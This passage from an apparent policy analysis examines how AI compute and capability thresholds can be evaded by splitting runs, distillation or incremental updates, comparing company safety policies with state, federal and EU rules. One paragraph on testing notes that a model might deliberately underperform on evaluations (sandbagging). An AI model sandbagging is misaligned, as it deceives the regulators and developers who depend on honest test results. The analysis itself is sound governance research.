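| Three of 33 percent, limit one-third | 2.35 times | None | One, at the second update |

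At the second update in the first row, the model is 1.14 × 1.14, or about 1.30, times the size of the reviewed version, well above the limit. After review, that version becomes the new baseline. Growth since the last review therefore triggers another review whenever it passes the limit, however small the steps. The developer can still make minor updates freely, because most of them need no review.

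This rule avoids the question of independent utility because the comparison works whether or not the updates are connected. Under NEPA's tests, the updates would probably be separate projects, since each is useful by itself. The previous-version rule has much the same weakness as the European directive's size limit for extensions, because both apply to each addition separately.

Developers could still avoid review in two ways. If a brief check counts as a review, each small update can reset the baseline, so the changes are never counted together. And if size is measured by training compute, the ratio stays at 1 when a developer adds tools or longer reasoning, however much the model improves.

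### How developers decide when to test again

AI companies met the baseline problem in their own safety policies before legislators did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced, had an unusually precise answer. Anthropic would first make a preliminary assessment of a model. It would test the model fully if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, which meant either of two things:

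- its performance in risky fields had improved by at least as much as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" would produce; or
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Effective compute combines the amount of training with its efficiency. If a developer uses three times as much compute and its methods become 1.4 times as efficient, effective compute rises by a factor of 4.2. A plain count of FLOP would miss the efficiency gain. Anthropic used a six-month time limit for fine-tuning and similar improvements because it had no good way to estimate their effect. The limit also covered better prompts and surrounding software. Only a comprehensive assessment reset the baseline, so small increases accumulated between assessments. If each step raised effective compute by 14 percent, the eleventh would have passed the fourfold threshold, unless six months had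 gone by first.

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and argued that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. That is a fair reason, but the change also gave untested improvements twice as long to build up.

Anthropic's current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no such numbers. Under it, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. The report includes each deployed model however little it differs from the one before, so it catches a series of small updates without needing a baseline for comparison. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It does the same within 30 days of determining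 that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

The rule for releases between reports could fail to catch a large change made in small steps. A public analysis can be a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model, and Anthropic distinguishes risk reports from system cards partly because the cards come out with each release. If every card contains some analysis of the relevant risks, every release can become part of the baseline for the next. A developer might reasonably conclude each time that a small update adds little risk to its predecessor, even if the updates together amount to a large change. The regular report limits the time such a change could be missed to a few months.

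Anthropic uses a better baseline in its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to reach double its earlier pace, probably because of automation. The earlier pace is the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models developed without significant help from AI. If progress normally multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, double the pace would multiply it by 81. If the baseline were updated each year, it would come to include the acceleration, and the threshold might never be met.

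OpenAI relies more on fixed levels. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a few kinds of dangerous ability, including biological and chemical ones. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" as the level at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as the level at which it could open new ones. A fixed level needs no baseline, because a model that reaches "High" in ten small steps has still reached it. But someone has to test the model after the step that takes it to that level. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company planned scalable tests to keep up with faster model updates, and that it can reopen an assessment when new data appear.

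| Policy | What prompts a new assessment | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Last comprehensively assessed model |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, regular reports | Three to six months | No comparison needed |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, between reports | "Significantly more capable" model released | All models with publicly analysed risks |
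| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | New data can reopen an assessment | Fixed levels, "High" and "Critical" |

These choices have started to matter legally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official framework under California's SB 53 and a public summary of the one it keeps under the EU's code of practice. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May 2026, the company said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that picks a weak baseline also weakens its legal duty.

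The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Version 3.4 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Developers have less reason to avoid a threshold that mainly triggers a published analysis, but such a threshold also does less to stop a dangerous model.

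### Splitting and outdated thresholds

A model may be below a threshold because its developer divided the work, or because the threshold is out of date. One way to tell is to estimate how much compute an equally capable model would need if trained from scratch in a single run with current methods. If that run would cross the threshold, the developer has gained something by dividing the work or reusing old weights, and an aggregation rule may help. If the run would also stay below the threshold, no aggregation rule can help, and the legislature needs a different threshold or a different measure.

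Compute thresholds go out of date quickly as algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that better algorithms double the effect of a given amount of compute every nine months. At that pace, they have had the effect of about four doublings of compute since Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Without splitting anything, a developer could now match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 FLOP using a sixteenth of the compute, or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold.

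Progress may have sped up since those estimates. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, loss falls as much in six months as it used to in about three and a half years. If that continues, a six-month interval between full tests allows much more progress than it did when Anthropic chose it.

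These figures don't show that the threshold has become outdated seven times as fast. Cotra and colleagues plot loss against each model's release date, and loss falls both when training becomes more efficient and when developers use more compute, which a compute threshold would catch. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained much larger models. If gw is right, part of the fall in loss came from greater compute use. Plotting loss against training compute would help separate the two causes.

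The data weaken one argument for replacing compute thresholds. Caputo warned in January 2025 that laws built on pretraining would become less effective if pretraining stopped producing gains. At the time, several leading companies were reportedly disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs. Pretraining at OpenAI has since improved faster than before. But Caputo's point about reasoning models doesn't depend on pretraining stalling, because reinforcement learning can add ability with little compute either way.

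Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues would use one to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That threshold has to rise, since more and more models will pass any fixed amount of compute. But if a legislature wants to review every model that could help someone make a weapon, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The July 2026 FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the threshold but not lower it, so it suits only the first purpose. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the Act's threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware.

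Updating a threshold's value may not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that laws also provide for replacing the measure it uses. Epoch AI thinks updating the value would work if only pretraining efficiency were changing, but doubts that it can keep up with new kinds of training whose effects nobody can yet predict well.

One possible replacement is a limit on loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), Anthropic's response, publishes the company's own loss curve and discusses the proposal's advantages and drawbacks. A loss limit would adjust automatically to more efficient pretraining. It would also be hard to avoid by splitting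 a run, because the loss of the finished weights is the same however many runs produced them. But as Kaplan explains, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a loss limit would miss the gains that took GPT-4o's successor from 48 to 77 percent. Regulators would also need a common test text, since a loss measured on OpenAI's private code is of little use for judging another company's model.

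### Triggers based on capability

A law could instead require review when a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. This test is closer to what legislators care about. It would apply equally to a model that became dangerous through one large training run, six small ones, distillation, reasoning training or better tools, and it would not become outdated as training became more efficient.

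The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 included a version of this. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the draft also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That would have fixed the performance baseline in 2024 and let the compute threshold fall as methods improved. The final bill left this out. Developers could have had trouble applying the test, because they would have had to predict a model's scores before training and know what a typical 10^26 model of 2024 could do, when no such model was known to exist.

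The main weakness of capability triggers is that they come late. Once there is a model to test, the developer has already spent the money to train it, and someone could steal its weights. Testing partway through training helps, but it misses abilities that come later from reinforcement learning or tools. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy partly addressed this by having staff forecast how much test results might improve before the next round of testing, though it described these forecasts as informal.

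Developers can also influence the result through how they test. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low, and there is no sign that it did this to stay below a threshold. But a company that wanted a low score could leave out the same techniques. Test conditions may also explain why WeirdML V2, one of the measures in Epoch AI's study of acceleration, showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A developer could also test an early version and release a later one, or stop testing when the scores approach the trigger. The model itself might underperform on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists among its research priorities.

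A law could limit this by requiring the developer to test the version it will release, with the tools and computation per answer that customers will have, and to report every run. Retests at fixed intervals would catch gains from later updates. Outside testers would also help if they can publish what they find. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. A regulator would need to see that evidence even if the public could not.

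Honest tests are also becoming less decisive. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the policy's threshold for automating entry-level research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it had crossed the threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about public models.

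A legislature could draw a sensible default from Anthropic's promise. When it's unclear from tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer should have to review it if it is clearly more capable than a named model that has already been reviewed. Compute can still trigger the first review, before there is a model to test.

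## Counting by developer, and official designation

Cumulative counts, teacher-based rules and capability tests all apply to a particular model, so a developer can still dispute what that model includes. A legislature can avoid some of these disputes by applying thresholds to the whole company, or by letting an official decide that a model needs review. It can also tell regulators to ignore arrangements meant to escape review.

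### Spending and revenue tests

New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, placed its main duties on large developers, defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. An undistilled model counted as a frontier model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, so the running total missed spending that was split among smaller models. Three models at $40 million each would have added nothing to the total, although together they cost $120 million. A company could have trained ten models with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP each, at a cost of nearly $1 billion by Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate, and its total would still have been zero.

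The total was also redundant for most developers, because anyone who had trained one undistilled frontier model had already spent more than $100 million on it. It mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled.

The amended act instead uses California's test of more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including the revenue of affiliates (companies under the same control). In California, New York and Illinois, this test only divides developers the law already covers by revenue. A company that has never used more than 10^26 operations on one model isn't a frontier developer, however much it earns. These laws can stop a developer from splitting a run to stay below the compute threshold because they also count the model's later training, and the revenue test doesn't make them any better at this.

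California adds affiliates' revenue together but not their compute. Suppose a parent company has one subsidiary train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another continue training it with the same amount. Neither subsidiary has used 10^26 FLOP. The state could argue that the parent is the developer because it directed both runs, but this isn't explicit in the definition. The EU's guidelines handle this better because they count work that others do on the provider's behalf. California could close the gap by adding affiliates' compute together too.

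A test of the company alone would apply whether or not the company had trained a large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose this kind of trigger, based for example on a company's total spending on AI research and development. Splitting a run doesn't reduce that spending, and neither does distilling a model or improving it in small steps. But regulators can learn little about any one model from a company's budget. Case A, a single run split into two halves, would cost about $120 million in total. If the trigger were $1 billion in spending, a smaller company could train that model without review, while a large company that made only harmless models would be covered.

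### What the federal bills count

Three bills before Congress would regulate frontier AI. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The original FRONTIER Act dates from July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft.

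The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, combines a model test with tests of the company's size:

| Tier | Conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly independent audit |
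| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

The spending figures cover development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation across all of a company's models and those of its affiliates, so a company can't lower them by dividing a training run. It also can't easily stay under them by spreading its spending over time, because staying below $1 billion over 36 months means spending less than about $28 million a month on average. But every tier also requires one model above 10^26 operations, so the bill, like the state laws, counts a company's spending only after one of its models has crossed that compute threshold.

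The bill's definition of an affiliate covers only control through an intermediary, so read literally, it excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting error, but a company near a spending or revenue limit would have reason to rely on it.

In case D, where an unrelated firm takes over the weights, the July text may work better than California's law. California's test depends on how much compute the person has used, while the federal bill's depends on whether an entity has trained a frontier model. The federal bill counts the original run plus any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The second firm in case D adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that already took 8 × 10^25, so it has arguably trained a model with a total of 1.2 × 10^26.

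Under the same reading, anyone who even slightly fine-tuned a published model already above the threshold would have trained a frontier model, because the bill sets no minimum for fine-tuning and its lowest tier has no minimum revenue. A court could avoid this by requiring the entity itself to have used 10^26 operations, but that would bring back California's gap.

The July text also counts compute from any other "substantial modification", but it defines that term as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, which may take no training. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write criteria for which changes are substantial. The criteria could require developers to add up small updates since the last full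 assessment, which would address the baseline problem without a new statute.

Published descriptions of the other two bills focus on duties. Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives a compute threshold for the SAFE AI Act or explains whether the bill adds together successive runs, affiliates or different firms. The comparison also doesn't give the MONITOR Act's definition of an advanced model. Some of the duties are still relevant to splitting.

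The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which none of the state laws requires. A vague definition of "advanced model" would therefore do more damage in this bill than in a law that only requires reports.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. In case C, they could examine both the unreleased teacher and the student, and would have a good chance of noticing that the two training runs belonged together. The bill would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require limits on how fast a company's capabilities grow, or on the inputs it uses to develop frontier models. If CAISI measured growth from a fixed date, ten small steps would count the same as one large one. If it limited inputs for the whole company, dividing them among several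 runs would not help the company avoid the limits. These provisions would help only if the company were already covered.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If algorithms keep improving at their earlier pace, their efficiency would double twice in that time, leaving a compute threshold written today out of date.

Federal definitions could also change the state ones. When the California Department of Technology recommends updates to SB 53's definitions, it must align them with any adopted in federal law, as far as that is consistent with the state law's purposes. New York has already copied California's wording, so a better or worse definition can spread quickly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) similarly expects the way California carries out its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

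### Designation by the European Commission

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can classify a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if the model's compute is below 10^25 FLOP. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The state laws and the July FRONTIER Act's coverage rules include no such power.

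An annex to the act lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on tests, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
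- the number of registered end users.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientific experts. It can demand documents from the provider and evaluate the model itself. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

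Splitting gives a developer little protection against this power, because the Commission can assess what the finished model does without first deciding how many runs produced it. The criteria also mention tools, so the Commission can take some account of improvements that leave the weights unchanged. It could designate the distilled student in case C for its own abilities or its wide use, without deciding how much of the teacher's compute to count.

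The definition of high-impact capabilities limits this because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, which keep improving. A student that matches last year's best model may fall short of this year's, although it is no safer than last year's model. The Commission might still rely on the student's reach, but the number of business users is a poor measure of danger, since a model that helps a novice make a weapon may have few users and one that 10,000 firms use to summarise meetings may be harmless.

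Like a capability trigger, designation tends to come late, and officials may not have enough evidence until after release. The act reduces this delay because its duty to notify covers any model with high-impact capabilities, and compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. Read literally, the duty requires a provider that finds such capabilities in a smaller model to notify the Commission within two weeks, without waiting for a designation. This is hard to enforce, because the provider usually knows most about the model and has a reason to rate its abilities low.

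The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model below the threshold so far. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how it will use its power to designate models.

The United States has come closer to designation in the past. Executive Order 14110 defined powerful "dual-use" models partly by their performance on dangerous tasks, as well as by an interim compute threshold. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that Congress can write a basic definition into a statute and let an agency issue and update a more technical one. The July FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary only part of that role. The Under Secretary must set thresholds that include dangerous models and exclude harmless ones, but may only raise them.

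### A general rule against avoidance

Other laws with size thresholds deal with splitting through a general clause. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before large mergers. Under one of the act's rules, the authorities must disregard any transaction or device the parties used to avoid notification, and apply the thresholds to the substance of the deal. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids a company to divide its services to stay below its thresholds, and the Commission can still designate a company that tries.

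No AI law or bill discussed here is known to contain a clause as broad as these, and the definitions in the July FRONTIER Act don't include one. California's vetoed SB 1047 came closest, because it treated a group of persons acting in concert as one person and let courts disregard corporate structures set up to avoid liability. These provisions covered who was responsible, while a general clause would also cover which training runs to count.

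For AI, such a clause could provide that if a developer arranges training runs, models or companies mainly to avoid review, the regulator must apply the threshold as if the arrangement had not been made. In case A, the regulator would treat the two halves as one run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It would do the same if two subsidiaries each trained half, or if a developer hired a supposedly unrelated firm to train the second half.

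The clause, unlike a test of intent alone, would not catch a developer who simply trained a smaller model, because the regulator would find nothing to add back.

A general clause would be much less effective in the other cases. In case B, the developer sells the first model for a year before improving it, which is ordinary business. In case C, the developer distills a large model into a small one that is cheaper to run, and would probably do this without a legal threshold. The unrelated firms in case D may never have spoken to each other. A regulator could seldom show that avoiding review was the main purpose in any of these cases. Congress could extend the clause to arrangements that merely have the effect of avoiding review, but then nearly every model just below the threshold would be open to dispute.

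The clause is therefore most useful as a supplement to fixed rules, which can cover ordinary development whatever its purpose. A regulator also has to find the schemes the clause forbids. According to research on compute governance, it could detect training hidden across several cloud providers if the providers share their records.

### The rules compared

The table below applies each type of rule, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, to the finished model in the four cases: a split run, later training by the same developer, a student of an unreleased teacher, and later training by an unrelated firm.

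| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each run counted separately | No | No | No | No |
| NEPA-style test for connected projects | Yes | Probably not | Depends on the teacher's other uses | No |
| Cumulative count for one developer | Yes | Yes | No | Apparently not |
| Cumulative count across firms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the second firm can learn the first firm's figure |
| Coverage through the teacher | No | No | Yes | No |
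| Revenue or spending test added to a model threshold | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Company-wide spending test alone | If the developer spends enough | If the developer spends enough | If the developer spends enough | If the second firm spends enough |
| Capability trigger | If the model reaches the set level | If the model reaches the set level | If the model reaches the set level | If the model reaches the set level |
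| Official designation | If officials find it capable enough | If officials find it capable enough | If officials find it capable enough | If officials find it capable enough |
| General clause against avoidance | If avoidance was the main purpose | Rarely | Rarely | Only if the firms are secretly cooperating |

No single compute-only rule covers all four cases. Combining a cumulative count across firms with coverage through the teacher model would cover them all, provided that developers pass on their compute figures. Designation and capability triggers can reach every case without those figures, but usually only after training.

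The spending test and the cumulative count could also work well together. A law could require any company that spends at least $1 billion in three years to report the compute behind every model it trains above, say, 10^25 FLOP, including the compute used to train inherited weights and teacher models. The regulator could then check the totals without relying on the developer's view of which runs belong together. Smaller companies would have to keep records only when they approached the model threshold.

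### How many models the rules would cover

A common objection to broad rules is that they will cover many harmless models. Even without any new rule, the number of models above a fixed compute threshold should grow quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (90 percent confidence intervals). In a 2025 projection, Epoch AI expected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

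The forecasts are difficult to check because leading companies often don't publish their training compute, and outsiders can only estimate how many models have passed 10^26 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of none at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10^25 by the middle of 2025. The reports that companies file under the new laws should eventually give a better count.

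An aggregation rule adds only models whose counted compute would otherwise fall below the threshold. Counting across firms, for instance, adds models that cross the threshold only when a second firm's training is included, and few firms can afford to add 10^25 FLOP or more. Covering student models because of their teacher could add far more, so that rule needs a minimum size for the student. Designation adds only the models that officials choose.

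Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Their median forecast is that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, close to the number Erben and colleagues recommend. But a moving threshold lets a model escape review just because someone else has trained a larger one. Developers would also find it harder to plan for, since they may not know how large a rival's run is.

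Tests applied to companies limit the number of regulated entities more reliably than tests applied to models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the July FRONTIER Act, puts about five companies in the bill's top tier. A company that trains twenty models is still one company, so the regulator's burden grows more slowly than the number of models. But a revenue test could exclude a new company that has a dangerous model and no revenue.

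### Well-funded companies with little revenue

An earlier federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would not have covered at all a company that raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a frontier model before selling anything. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft required every frontier developer to have more than $50 million in revenue, while the state laws apply a revenue test only to large developers. The LessWrong post had criticised this as the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions without a product.

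The post described the FRONTIER Act as a welcome solution because its lowest tier has no revenue test, so transparency and incident-reporting duties begin the day a developer crosses the compute threshold. But the solution is only partial, because under the July text a company is a large developer only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests. A company that spent $2 billion in three years, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and had no revenue would have to report incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit.

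California's law has the same gap. The company would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a framework or send the state summaries of risks from internal use. If it never deployed the model, it would not have to publish a transparency report either. A company that uses its best model only for internal research could stay in this position for years.

Congress could remove most of the gap by changing "both" to "either" in the FRONTIER Act's definition, perhaps with a higher revenue figure to avoid covering small companies. Small companies are exempted because compliance would take too much of their money. A company that can spend $1 billion on AI development can afford an audit, wherever the money came from.

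### Uncertainty and official discretion

Designation and general clauses make it harder for a developer to know in advance whether the law covers a model. California has to consider this uncertainty when it reviews SB 53's definitions. Developers face little uncertainty under a compute threshold, but more when officials decide after testing the finished model.

Some of the uncertainty can be avoided if designation applies only from the date of the decision and the developer has time to comply. The regulator could also give advance rulings, as tax authorities do. A developer that planned to train its model again in a year could disclose the plan and ask whether the two runs would count as one. If the developer later departed from the plan, the ruling would no longer protect it.

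Official discretion raises a more difficult objection, because officials who can choose models can use that power to favour particular companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, writes in its proposal for federal legislation that the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A company that can't find out why officials stopped its model can't tell whether they treated its competitors the same way. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

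By contrast, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have tightly limited officials' discretion over which models were covered. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models above the bill's compute threshold would have had to join a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. The Secretary of Energy could have proposed a new definition of the covered models, but it would have taken effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This would have kept an official from extending the law to a disfavoured company, but it would also have let developers use a new way of avoiding the threshold until Congress acted.

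The EU's procedure is a reasonable compromise, with listed criteria, expert alerts and a right to ask for reassessment. A US version could add a deadline for the decision, published reasons and quick review by a court. Limiting the effects of designation would also help. If designation only required a full evaluation, a developer would lose some time and money from a mistaken decision. An immediate block on release could make the developer lose its place in the market, so an official should need stronger evidence to impose one.

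Officials can also misuse discretion by doing nothing. The AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model but does not require it to, and sets no deadline for responding to an alert from the scientific panel. A government that wants its own AI companies to succeed might ignore a model that is plainly as capable as others under review. Requiring the regulator to answer each alert publicly, with reasons, would make that harder.
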